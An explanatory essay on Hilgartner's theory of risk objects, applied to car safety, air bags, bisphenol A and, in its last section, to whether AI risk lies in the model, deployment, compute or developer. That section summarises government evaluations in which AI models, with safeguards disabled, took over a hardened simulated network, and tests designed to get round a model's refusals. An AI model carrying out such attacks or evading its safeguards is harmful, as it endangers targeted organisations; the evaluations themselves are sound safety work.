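# Hilgartner's Risk Objects and What Counts as "the AI Risk"

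## What is a risk object, and what did Hilgartner argue?

A risk object is a thing, activity or person that people consider a source of danger. Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist at Cornell University, set out the idea in a 1992 chapter, "The Social Construction of Risk Objects: Or, How to Pry Open Networks of Risk". Hilgartner argued that something becomes publicly recognised as dangerous only when somebody singles it out and connects it to a harm, and that doing so largely settles who takes the blame and who must act. People disagree about artificial intelligence (AI) in this way: some locate the danger in the trained program, others in how businesses use it, the computing power behind it or the company that built it. A car crash, an example Hilgartner has used, is a simpler illustration of the theory.

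The chapter appeared in *Organizations, Uncertainties, and Risk* (1992), edited by James F. Short Jr. and Lee Clarke. The book deals with how large organisations, including manufacturers and the agencies that set safety standards, make decisions about risk. This account draws on passages that later scholars quote from the chapter, and on the slides of Hilgartner's talk *The Politics of Risk*, given at least two decades after the chapter appeared.

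### Starting before the hazard

Hilgartner objected to the habit of taking the hazard as given. In what scholars call the realist view, dangers are objective features of the world. Experts work out how likely a bad event is and how bad it would be, and an organisation then decides what to do about it. *Organizations, risk translation, and the ecology of risks* (Hardy and Maguire, 2020) cites Hilgartner's 1992 chapter for its description of this view.

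A good deal of social science research has taken hazards as given and tried to explain why people see them so differently. Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that a society's institutions draw attention to some dangers and away from others. Other researchers then tested whether the kind of institution people live under predicts what they fear, and found only weak evidence that it does, according to von Scheve and Lange (2023) in *Risk entanglement and the social relationality of risk*. Von Scheve and Lange place Hilgartner's work in a different strand of research, on how something comes to count as a danger in the first place. On this account, people produce an object's riskiness by how they describe and frame it, rather than finding it in the object itself, and others may reject their description.

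Calling a risk "constructed" is compatible with the harm being real, since people die in car crashes whatever anyone calls the cause. Hardy and Maguire point out that scholars of this school accept that organisations use scientific methods to measure risk. But these scholars deny that measuring uncovers a risk that was already there. In their view, the authority of the methods allows somebody to name an object and tie it to a harm.

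That is a strong claim, and most of Hilgartner's theory does not depend on it. Someone can accept that a car's tendency to skid is a physical fact, demonstrable on a test track, and still ask why people began to treat the skid, rather than the driver, as the problem.

### The object, the harm and the linkage

Hilgartner wrote that a risk has "at least three conceptual elements": an object that people take to pose the risk; a putative harm, which is the damage they say the object could cause; and a linkage between the two, "alleging some form of causation". In the slides, Hilgartner draws this as an arrow from risk object to harm, labeled "causal linkage". The words "putative" and "alleging" leave open whether the harm will happen and whether the object would cause it, so the same description fits both a well-founded warning and a baseless scare.

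In the 1950s, car crashes were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year and severely injuring several times as many. Independent researchers urged design changes that would reduce the injuries, but manufacturers argued against most of them. The Berkeley Media Studies Group (BMSG, 2004) summarizes the manufacturers' position as the claim that the user, not the product, was causing the injuries. In Hilgartner's terms, this position makes the driver the object, death or injury the harm, and bad driving the linkage.

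Two things have to happen before a description like this can take hold. As Boholm and Corvellec (2015), in *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*, put it in their reading of the chapter, people must first construct the thing as an object, and must then establish a link between that object and a putative harm. "Object" has a very wide sense. Their examples are lightning, a cell phone, smoking and the virginity of girls. (Their own earlier article, *A relational theory of risk* (2011), had added a further element, the valued thing under threat, or "object at risk".)

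The first of these steps is easy to miss because many objects, such as drivers, seem ready-made. Others have to be singled out and named, as the "second collision" was. Hilgartner lists it first among the risk objects of Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the car makers. In the first collision, the car hits something. In the second, a fraction of a second later, the people inside hit the dashboard, windscreen or steering column. This had happened in crashes for as long as there had been cars, but until it had a name it was just part of "the crash", and it was hard to demand that anyone fix it. Once it was named, an advocate could take the second step and argue that hard dashboards and rigid steering columns were killing people who might have survived the first impact.

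The harm has shifted a little. Someone who blames the driver is mostly explaining why the car crashed, while someone who points to the second collision is explaining why the occupant died. Both accounts can be true of the same accident. The two sides in the quarrel over car safety were often answering different questions, which helps explain much of their disagreement.

### Networks of risk

A car crash has many causes. The driver may have glanced away, the road may have curved, and the tyres may have been worn. The dashboard may have been bare metal because the manufacturer decided that padding cost too much and no law required it. The "network of risk" in Hilgartner's subtitle is the connected set of people, devices, organisations and rules behind a harm. Any part of this network could be treated as a risk object.

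The network itself does not determine which part people will name. Elvebakk's *Citizenship in Collision* (2019), a study of Norwegian road safety that uses Hilgartner's concept, argues that the processes leading to a harm have, in principle, endless branches. One can always ask what lay behind the worn tyre, and what lay behind that. In practice people stop somewhere, and Elvebakk lists bad luck, acts of God and human error as customary stopping places. In one fatal crash that Elvebakk describes, road officials stopped at human error, while accident investigators traced the causes further, to an unsafe driveway.

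Explanations of accidents have long stopped at "human error". Braun and Randell (2020) observe that the safety case for self-driving cars relies heavily on one much-cited statistic, that human error accounts for 93 per cent of car accidents. If the driver is the fault, the remedy is to replace the driver with a computer. The figure may well be a fair count of crashes in which a driver did something wrong, but it is a poor guide to what else was wrong in the same crashes. A count of the deaths that a better car interior would have prevented might also give a high percentage. The two figures would not conflict, because causes overlap and their shares need not add up to a hundred. Citing the 93 per cent figure lends the authority of measurement to just one branch of the network.

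People usually don't notice the network. Hilgartner illustrates this with the American presidential election of November 2000, which was decided by a margin of 537 votes out of the six million cast in Florida. News coverage, recounts and lawsuits then exposed what Hilgartner calls a "sprawling, cobbled together technological system", which could fail through its most mundane components as well as through poor maintenance, negligence and corruption. One of those components was Palm Beach's "butterfly" ballot, which listed the candidates on two facing pages. Few people would previously have thought of a ballot's layout as a danger, but after the election it became a risk object. Competing accounts located the danger in the officials who had approved the ballot or the voters who had misread it.

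Early in the talk, Hilgartner attributes some of the turning points of recent presidencies to "technological" failures, then repeats the sentence with "sociotechnical" instead, to include people and institutions among the parts that failed. On a slide about Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in 2005, he denies that there are any "natural" disasters. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, since there was a storm, but it is a good point about risk objects. Calling the flood natural makes the storm the risk object, and no one can hold a storm to account. The network also included the levees and the agencies responsible for them.

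### Emplacing and displacing

Definitions of this kind change through what Hilgartner describes as a "dynamic process" in which people emplace and displace risks. To emplace something is to establish it as a risk object. According to the slides, people do this by claiming or showing that the risk exists and is significant, or by challenging the adequacy of existing controls. To displace it, they deny or disprove that the risk exists or matters, or they institute controls that are "adequate". The quotation marks are Hilgartner's, presumably because the parties disagree about what is adequate.

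The Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined compact car that General Motors sold in the 1960s, is also among Nader's risk objects and illustrates all four moves. A critic emplaces the Corvair by using accidents and test results to show that it goes out of control in bends. If the manufacturer replies that owners need only keep their tyres at the recommended pressures, the critic can drop the question of whether the danger exists and attack the control by arguing that ordinary owners will not check their tyres that often. The manufacturer can try to displace the car by showing that it handles no worse than its rivals, or try to control the danger by fitting a new suspension and persuading people that this is enough.

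If the manufacturer displaces a risk by successfully denying it, nobody has anything to do, but if it fits a control, it concedes that there was a danger, and somebody must keep making sure that the control works. Critics can also use a public failure of the control to argue for emplacing the object again. Katrina fits this pattern. Hilgartner says that the disaster exposed the disorder of supposedly manageable systems, and that restoring order took "discursive containment" as well as material repairs, meaning that officials had to calm the argument as well as mend the levees. Public inquiries are one way of calming the argument, though Hilgartner regards them as an effort to reassure that may not succeed.

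The car makers of the 1950s also seem to have displaced one risk object by emplacing another, a method the slides do not list. They did not need to show that cars were harmless as long as the public conversation was about drivers. A dangerous driver does not make a dangerous dashboard safe, but public attention is limited. According to BMSG, the industry's marketing, public relations and "research" largely determined what information people had at the time, while the few advocates of safer design got little notice.

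### Who has to act

Hilgartner argues that changing whether and how people define a risk object can "redistribute responsibility for risks" (p. 47 of the volume, quoted by Hardy and Maguire). It can also change where decisions are made and determine who has the right, and who has the obligation, to "do something".

When the driver is treated as the risk object, the driver is held responsible. The decisions that matter are those the driver makes on the road and those a court or licensing office later makes about the driver. Managing the risk is a job for police, driving instructors and judges, not the manufacturer.

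With Nader's list, the work of reducing risk would fall on very different parties. Hilgartner gives the list without comment, so this is an inference from its entries. If the risk object is the second collision, every manufacturer has to act, because every car has an interior that people can hit. The remedies (padding, belts, a steering column that gives way) require little or no skill from the driver. If the risk object is the Corvair, only General Motors has to act. It might have to withdraw the car, and its competitors could go on as before.

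The next entry, "built-in oversteer", narrows the target further. Oversteer is the tendency of a car to turn more sharply than the driver intends, as the rear wheels lose their grip and swing outwards. The engineers responsible for the suspension must now act, and the Corvair can stay on sale once they have changed it. Calling the oversteer "built-in" also shifts blame from the driver, whom the police would have held responsible for a skid, to a property the car had when it left the factory.

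The list moves beyond engineering with "irresponsible corporate officials". A new suspension would not deal with this risk object, because the same people would approve the next car. Directors, shareholders or the courts would have to remove or punish them. The last named entry is inadequate regulation, which makes legislators and public agencies responsible. The officials could even defend themselves by saying they had done everything the law required. The slide ends with "Etc.", which suits a network with no natural boundary.

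These definitions are compatible, and Nader held all of them at once, but they differ in how well they assign the duty to act to those with the power to act. Hilgartner distinguishes the right to act from the obligation to act, and someone can have one without the other. A motorist of the 1950s had an obligation to drive safely but no say over the dashboard. The manufacturer controlled the dashboard completely and had no obligation to change it as long as the driver was the accepted risk object.

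A definition of a risk can be true even when it benefits the people who promote it. Drivers do make mistakes, and the manufacturers' interest in saying so does not make it false. The page 47 passage supports only the suspicion that when there are several true causes, people will tend to emphasize the one that leaves the work to somebody else. Hardy and Maguire, who discuss the passage under their own term "risk translation", report that other researchers have seen governments do something similar. By encouraging citizens to think of themselves as enterprising, governments turned unemployment, old age and illness from risks that the state carried into risks for each person to plan against. In American car safety, Wetmore (2004), in *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities*, found that those who controlled the precise definition of the risk had an advantage in deciding both the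 solution and the responsibilities that came with it.

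## Does the theory hold up in studied cases, and what does it leave out?

Wetmore drew that conclusion from two American disputes some thirty years apart. In the 1960s, safety specialists argued over whether to focus on preventing crashes ("crash avoidance") or on protecting the people inside when a crash happens ("crashworthiness"). In the mid-1990s, critics blamed air bags for dozens of deaths. According to *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities*, some advocates favoured technical devices because they expected them to be more obedient and reliable than the American public. Other organisations resisted, because giving a task to a device also changed what everyone else in the network had to do. Two later studies, one of Norwegian roads and one of a chemical in plastic, apply Hilgartner's concept directly.

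### Air bags and the duties of motorists

The crashworthiness case only partly supports the claim that redefining a risk moves responsibility. The new definition narrowed the choice of who had to act, but it moved only some of the responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer. In the 1970s, supporters of crashworthiness proposed air bags, compulsory seat-belt laws, and ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting until the occupants buckle up. The abstract of a later article by Wetmore, posted on the Legal History Blog (2015), describes these proposals as experiments in distributing responsibility. All of them address the second collision, but air bags require the manufacturer to act, while belt laws require the motorist to.

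Wetmore (2005), in *Monitoring Air Bag Performance*, follows the later dispute through test reports, letters to the regulator and press coverage. In a government crash test in 1991, an air bag threw a rear-facing infant seat into the back of the car. The manufacturers then asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to require a warning label. None wanted to warn buyers voluntarily, because a competitor that kept quiet might gain sales.

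By November 1996 NHTSA had attributed about fifty deaths to air bags, including those of 31 children, and estimated that air bags had saved 1,664 lives. A new design would take years and would not help the millions of people who already had the old one. So NHTSA, the car companies and the insurers made motorists responsible for restraining every passenger, putting children up to the age of twelve in the back, and sitting at least ten inches from the air bag. Advocates had promoted safety devices as a way to compensate for irresponsible motorists, but once the air bag was itself a risk object, controlling it required motorists to be more careful than before.

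Engineers traced part of the danger to the government's safety ratings. The tests behind the ratings used adult male dummies at high speed, which favoured very fast, powerful air bags. NHTSA relaxed some of its rules, and manufacturers fitted gentler air bags.

Deaths attributed to air bags fell from 43 in 1997 to 11 in 2000. Wetmore reports that most experts credited the public, since few cars on the road yet had the new design. A later NHTSA evaluation found that the redesigned air bags caused 83 per cent fewer deaths in low-speed crashes than the first generation. These findings can both be right, because the evaluation compared two kinds of air bag, while the experts were explaining a fall in deaths across all cars. But most of the credit goes to parents in the experts' explanation and to engineers in the evaluation.

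### Young drivers and an unsafe driveway

Elvebakk's study concerns how people count accidents as well as whom they blame. Norwegian road officials traditionally worked from aggregated figures. Since 1977 the police, the statistics office and the road authorities have shared a form that records details such as the time and place of an accident and the age and sex of those involved. There are about 9,000 reports a year. Young drivers appeared in them disproportionately often, which helped make "the young driver" a risk object, and the authorities changed driver education in response. Elvebakk argues that in this system people are risk objects only as members of a group. A single hazard, such as a badly placed driveway, would never show up in the aggregated figures.

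Norway then extended its air accident investigation board to cover road accidents. The new section published its first report in 2006 and has since produced three to eight a year, mostly on single accidents. By law it does not assign blame. Elvebakk read these reports and government papers, and interviewed staff at the board, the roads directorate and the transport ministry.

Several interviewees brought up the crash that led the board to name the unsafe driveway. In September 2005 an 18-year-old was driving to school with a friend when a lorry hit their car as she turned onto the main road, killing her. The board recommended detailed requirements for visibility from driveways, a clearer right of way, and a study comparing new drivers' accidents with their performance in training. An employee of the roads directorate replied that it was "her own driveway, and inattention", and that inspecting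 every driveway in Norway would take about a hundred person-years each year.

The employee had a point, though this could easily be read as an agency avoiding work. The roads administration values a statistical life at about 35 million kroner and looks for the measures that save the most lives for the money. The board's own investigator conceded that poor visibility probably did not account for many accidents. Elvebakk shows convincingly that each description of the crash came with its own idea of who should do what. But the study records a demand for new duties and the resistance to it, not a completed transfer.

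### A chemical that nobody could classify

Hardy and Maguire chose a case in which scientists disagreed about whether there was any harm, whereas the injury in a road crash is not in doubt. Their case was bisphenol A (BPA), a synthetic chemical used in baby bottles, water bottles and the linings of food cans. From the early 1990s, endocrinologists, who study hormones, reported that it could have effects at very low doses. Toxicologists objected that this contradicted a basic principle of their field, "the dose makes the poison".

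Hardy and Maguire collected scientific articles, news coverage and organisations' own documents on the chemical BPA in Canada and Australia from 1993 to 2013, and interviewed people from the main groups in 2011 and 2012. They coded what each group described as a threat to itself, which was often something other than BPA. In what Hardy and Maguire call "risk translation", organisations that could not tell whether BPA was dangerous dealt instead with a risk they already knew how to handle, such as damage to their reputation.

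| Group | Threat it acted on | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicologists | Unproven methods discrediting science | Ran standard tests, which found little harm |
| Endocrinologists | Outdated methods discrediting science | Developed low-dose tests, which found harm |
| Manufacturers | New regulation | Funded research and argued that BPA was safe |
| Retailers | A consumer backlash | Withdrew products and sold "BPA-free" ones |
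| Campaign groups | Loss of credibility and donations | Lobbied, and published their own tests |
| Canadian regulators | Procedures unsuited to chemicals like BPA | Changed the procedures and found BPA toxic |
| Australian regulators | Pressure to abandon sound procedures | Kept the procedures and found no risk |

Mountain Equipment Co-op, a Canadian retailer, stopped selling polycarbonate bottles in December 2007, four months before the Canadian government published its draft finding on BPA, a chemical used to make them. The company told customers that the bottles were "not defective" and that it was responding to their concern. It did not have to decide whether BPA was harmful, but treating the chemical as dangerous made it look more dangerous, which put pressure on other shops. By 2013 Canada, the European Union, the United States, China and several other countries had banned baby bottles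 containing BPA. Hardy and Maguire found no sign that the Canadian shops, campaigners and regulators had formed a coalition.

The comparison between Canada and Australia is the closest these studies come to an experiment, because the two countries regulate chemicals in similar ways. Their regulators defined the problem differently and reached opposite conclusions about the same substance. Yet the official definition did not determine what Australian shops sold. In 2010 large retailers there agreed to phase out the bottles anyway, under a voluntary scheme that the government coordinated.

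It is also hard to tell how much effect the definitions themselves had. In the American and Canadian cases, definitions and duties changed together, as Hilgartner's theory predicts, but other things were changing too. In Canada, studies reporting harm were accumulating, campaigners were lobbying, and the government had started a new programme in 2006 to assess chemicals already in use. Any of these could have produced both the new definition and the ban. Cases in which people tried and failed to establish a risk object would help, but Hardy and Maguire acknowledge that they followed only a success. They sketch a contrasting case, genetically modified crops in the United States, but rely on other researchers' work for it.

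Hardy and Maguire also argue that organisations' interests follow from how they translate a risk, rather than the other way round. If BPA's manufacturers had worried about their reputation instead of regulation, they suggest, the manufacturers might have developed substitutes. That may be true, but a company that sells BPA has an obvious reason to worry about a ban, and the study includes no manufacturer that saw the risk differently. Hilgartner's simpler suggestion, that people can gain by redefining a risk, fits the manufacturers at least as well.

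### What is at risk, and for whom?

Boholm and Corvellec think Hilgartner's account neglects the object at risk and the culture that makes a link between threat and harm believable. In one of their examples, a dog is dangerous to something people care about, such as a child in a park. To its owner, the same dog may be the thing to protect, and the threat may be an official with the power to have it put down. People also rely on shared cultural beliefs about what certain dogs are like, and a label such as "dangerous dogs" treats many different animals as one kind of thing. Raw milk raises a similar problem. In a keynote talk, Brown (2021) cites Alanna Linn's study of Australian food regulation, which questions the assumption that raw milk is a single entity and always dangerous.

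A defender of Hilgartner could answer that a harm is always a harm to something, so the "putative harm" already includes the object at risk. This answer works well enough for the dog, but less well for a Swedish railway tunnel that Boholm and Corvellec also discuss. Groundwater leaked into the tunnel, weakening it and drying out the farmland above. The engineers saw the water as a threat to the tunnel, while the farmers saw the tunnel as a threat to the harvest. Both groups could agree on every fact about the leak and still disagree about what the danger was, because they wanted to protect different things. Naming the object at risk makes such disagreements much easier to see.

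von Scheve and Lange add that such a disagreement has practical effects on the people involved. Engineers who work on the rock may lower the groundwater further, and farmers who protest may force the railway company to pay for reinforcement. Each group then becomes a risk object for the other.

Christoffersen, in *Risk, Danger, and Trust* (2018), refines Boholm and Corvellec's theory by separating risk from danger. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had drawn one such distinction, in which a possible harm is a risk for the person who makes the decision and a danger for the people the decision affects. In Luhmann's terms, a parent who puts a child in the front seat takes a risk, and the child faces a danger. Hilgartner's questions about who has the right and the obligation to act do not quite capture the child's position, because the child has neither.

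Christoffersen also argues that people exclude a threatening object only if they distrust it. A parent can accept that an air bag might kill a child and still trust it enough to keep it and seat the child in the back. This is a useful addition, though Hilgartner's account can accommodate it, since a control displaces a risk only when people accept the control as adequate. Finally, Christoffersen suggests asking whether a harm originates in the injured party or in the surroundings. This distinction describes the quarrel between those who blamed drivers and those who blamed cars well, but Hilgartner's choice of risk object already covers most of it.

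### The realist objection

A realist can accept all these additions and still think they miss the point. Brown quotes the sociologist Eugene Rosa, who in 1998 defined risk as a situation or event in which something of human value "has been put at stake" and the outcome is uncertain. On this definition, putting an infant seat in front of an air bag was a risk before any engineer tested it. Persson similarly argues in *Objektiva risker* (2003) that a useful understanding of risk has to begin by recognising the object side of risks as real.

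Boholm and Corvellec reply that "constructed" does not mean arbitrary. People share their ideas of what is dangerous and have to give reasons for them, and scientific evidence carries particular weight. The air bag dispute supports this. NHTSA at first maintained that the victims had died because they were unrestrained. Documented deaths of children wearing seat belts ended that argument, according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026). Risk objects can also weaken when the facts change. The risk per kilometre for Norwegian drivers aged 18 and 19 fell by 40 per cent in four years, and Elvebakk notes that the young driver, long a very stable risk object, had begun to change as well.

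This is a good answer to the charge that any definition is acceptable, but it gives no way to choose between definitions that fit the evidence. Of the 31 children in NHTSA's count, 18 were unrestrained and nine were infants in rear-facing seats. One could truthfully blame the missing belts, the force of the air bags or the tests that favored that force. Time's *The Air Bag Safety Saga* reported that Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, blamed the government and the manufacturers for not teaching the public basic precautions. The problem is worse with BPA, because the two groups of scientists disagreed about which tests should count as evidence.

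Ricardo Martinez, who ran NHTSA during the air bag crisis, had been an emergency doctor and set priorities by urgency. Parents could move their children to the back seat that day, so he started with them and left redesigning the air bags for later. This was a sensible way to decide what to do first, but it did not settle who was at fault for the deaths.

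## Is the AI risk the model, the deployment, the compute or the developer?

Suppose a company fills a data centre with chips. A developer rents them for three months, trains a model and puts it on sale. A software firm builds the model into an assistant for network engineers and lets it run commands on other computers. One customer, who opened an account with a stolen bank card, uses the assistant to attack a furniture wholesaler that has put off a security update for six weeks. By morning the customer has the bank details of everyone on the wholesaler's payroll.

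This invented theft has a network of risk, just as a car crash does. The police would start with the customer, and an insurer would ask about the update. Arguments over AI policy are mostly about links further back: the model, its deployment, the computing power ("compute") and the developer. People making these arguments seldom describe them as a contest between risk objects, and few published works apply Hilgartner's theory to AI, so putting their proposals into his terms is an interpretation.

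*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough count of where writers on AI place the cause. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 published documents and records what each document presents as the main cause of each risk. Of the risks the coders could classify, the documents attribute 42 per cent to AI systems and 38 per cent to human beings. The rest have an unclear cause or come from the two interacting. An earlier version had a wider gap, 51 per cent to 34, according to MIT Sloan. The narrowing is weak evidence about AI itself, because the database grew between versions and the coders record what documents assert.

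The "human" category also covers the thief, the engineer who picked poor training data and the designer with bad intentions, so it cannot separate users from developers. Still, Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks labelled "human" by requiring training and those labelled "AI" through technical standards. The label a coder chooses would then help decide whether regulators require training or a product redesign.

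### The model

Those who blame the model say that its abilities let the customer carry out a break-in that would otherwise have taken a skilled team. Their rule would be to test models for dangerous abilities and hold back any that cross a limit. OpenAI has set such a limit. It rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

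On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published test results that bear on that limit. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Only that April, AISI had reported the first model to beat its small, weakly defended network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A typical success by the newest model cost $168. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

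The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public use. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, also reports that the network had automated protection but no real users and no security staff, human or AI, responding to the attack. A setup mistake also gave the models better starting access than AISI intended.

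AISI's test held the network, the goal and the lack of defenders fixed and changed the model, so only the model could account for the difference between 12 successes and none. If AISI had kept GPT-6.2 Astra and switched the safeguards or the defenders on and off, it might have found just as large a difference, and people would have read the result as evidence about deployment. The design was reasonable because AISI wanted to know what the models could do, but the result cannot show that the model matters more than the conditions AISI held fixed.

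The verdict also depends on the target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 17 per cent of the Hard ones. Both evaluators found a large jump from one model to the next, which is good evidence that something about the model had changed. They differ on how much the new model can break into, which depends on how well the targets are defended.

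The best argument for treating the model as the risk object is that controls added after a model is built may not last. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's monitoring. In 2025 AISI found that these open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability. It later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the best models' most recent jumps. If they do, an ability that a developer now sells behind safeguards could soon be available without those safeguards.

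By contrast, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that "model capabilities are sources of risks, not risks themselves". A capability score leaves out who might attack, whom they would choose and how the harm would come about. Hilgartner's term for a source of risk is "risk object", so the model still counts as one under this argument. Touzet and colleagues are criticising developers for measuring the object carefully but neglecting the linkage and the harm. A high score may show that the model could break into the wholesaler's network, but not how likely anyone is to try or what the wholesaler would lose.

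### The deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took the objection further in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), arguing that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model does not have. A request for a persuasive marketing email looks the same whether it comes from a shop or a swindler, and the harm may lie in a link that the swindler adds afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email filters and web browsers.

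If the wholesaler had hired a consultant to look for weaknesses, the consultant might have typed the same instructions as the thief. Only the consultant would have had permission, which the software firm could check by making customers prove that they control a network before the assistant will work on it. The best argument for treating deployment as the risk object is that the people nearest the use can know things, such as who has permission, that nobody could build into the model.

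Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They found that the papers often described AI as a rival agent and rarely discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, and they urge more attention to how AI is embedded in society. They ran their search in September 2024, so the papers predate models that can break into a hardened network unaided. Some of what Bareis and colleagues call speculative now looks less speculative, but the papers' neglect of companies and infrastructure is still a gap.

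The European Union's AI Act uses deployment as a risk object in its rules for high-risk systems. The rules cover AI in products that already need safety checks, as well as listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system that ranks job applicants can fall under these rules, but the same model used to write a restaurant menu does not. The seller of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it and make human oversight possible, and the organisation using it also has duties. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

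In *Possible Harms of Artificial Intelligence and the EU AI Act* (2024), the sociologist Isabel Kusche examines how the Act defines harm. Earlier laws on nuclear energy or genetic engineering dealt with health, safety and the environment. The AI Act adds harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, and Kusche argues that this makes the range of possible harms almost unlimited. Courts constantly weigh such rights against one another, so somebody has to judge whether restricting one amounts to a harm. She considers each item on the Act's high-risk list plausible but finds no rule from which the list follows. The European Commission may add uses that pose an "equivalent" risk, but the Act gives no method for establishing equivalence.

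Kusche works with Luhmann's theory and cites Hilgartner only in passing, among authors who have shown that risk cannot be measured objectively. The argument still fits Hilgartner's account, because negotiators emplaced certain uses as risk objects by listing them, and the listing creates the duties. In Boholm and Corvellec's terms, the Act is unusually explicit about the objects at risk, which are people's rights, and much vaguer about what connects a particular use to those rights.

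Records of past harm seem to support treating deployment as the risk, but people rarely report an incident until somebody is using the system. In one version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, almost all reported incidents occurred after deployment and only 2 per cent before. By the same count, almost every car death would be "post-sale", including those caused by a steering column that engineers had designed years earlier. The tracker also classed 35 per cent of incidents as high-risk under the Act and 3 per cent as prohibited, which leaves more than half outside both categories. The theft from the wholesaler would probably be outside them too, since neither obviously covers an assistant for network engineers at an ordinary business.

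A more serious problem is that the deployer may have a duty to act but lack the means. The software firm can limit what the assistant is allowed to do, but it did not train the model and may not know what the model is capable of. The wholesaler is even worse off, because it never chose to use AI. Constantin reports that after AISI published its results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. This advice is sensible, and like telling parents to put their children in the back seat, it gives the work to the people who face the danger.

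The line between model and deployment is also less clear than either side tends to assume. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra itself to refuse forbidden cyber requests, and in tests designed to get round its safeguards the model refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. As part of the deployment, OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. A customer whose request fails may be unable to tell whether the model's training or the account limits were responsible.

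### The compute

People who see a risk in compute generally argue that more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do harm on a larger scale. Few of them think that chips are dangerous in themselves. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that a chip performs. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, though it may argue that its model is an exception.

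One can estimate the figure for a standard language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process corrects it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

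6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,

which is below the line. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the result is 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well above it. The smaller model would cross the line too if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens, although it would have no more parameters than before.

The strongest point in favour of compute is that a regulator can use it before there is a model to test, because the developer already knows roughly how much compute it will buy. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the measure on these grounds, as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. On that view, compute is like the age of a driver in the Norwegian accident figures, a recorded number that officials use to decide where to look, and is hardly a risk object.

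Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models were outperforming larger, older ones, and developers could improve a finished model with techniques that added little to its total training compute. A fixed threshold would therefore miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones.

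Events in 2025 gave this criticism more force. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. The formula, applied to the parameters in use, gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 as the basis for R1, which performed nearly as well as OpenAI's leading public reasoning model on many tests. Meanwhile, more and more models were reaching the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted over 30 at or above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the middle of that year.

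By 2026 the compute used to run a model, which training totals leave out, had also become important. In AISI's test GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in a typical run, and Zorz reports AISI's view that a higher token limit could improve the results. Some of the 2026 proposals to pace AI development accordingly measure a model's capabilities instead of its training compute. The Act's training-compute threshold remains in force, however, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The rules that treat compute as a sign of danger are therefore already enforceable, while the rules for high-risk uses are still at least a year away.

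### The developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company. They argued that the law should single out the largest AI developers by a feature of the business, such as its research spending, and then examine each company's conduct as a whole. On this view, the company's decisions link it to the harm. The developer in the invented case chose what to train, how long to test it, which customers to accept and how to protect the weights from theft.

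This approach has clear advantages over a rule for each model. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and because the Act exempts research, it is disputed whether the Act covers that period. Poor security or a habit of rushing tests would also carry over from one model to the next, as in Nader's complaint about "irresponsible corporate officials". A company-wide rule can address such habits without anyone having to decide when one model ends and another begins. It also spares small firms, which is partly why it appealed to Ball and Ramakrishnan.

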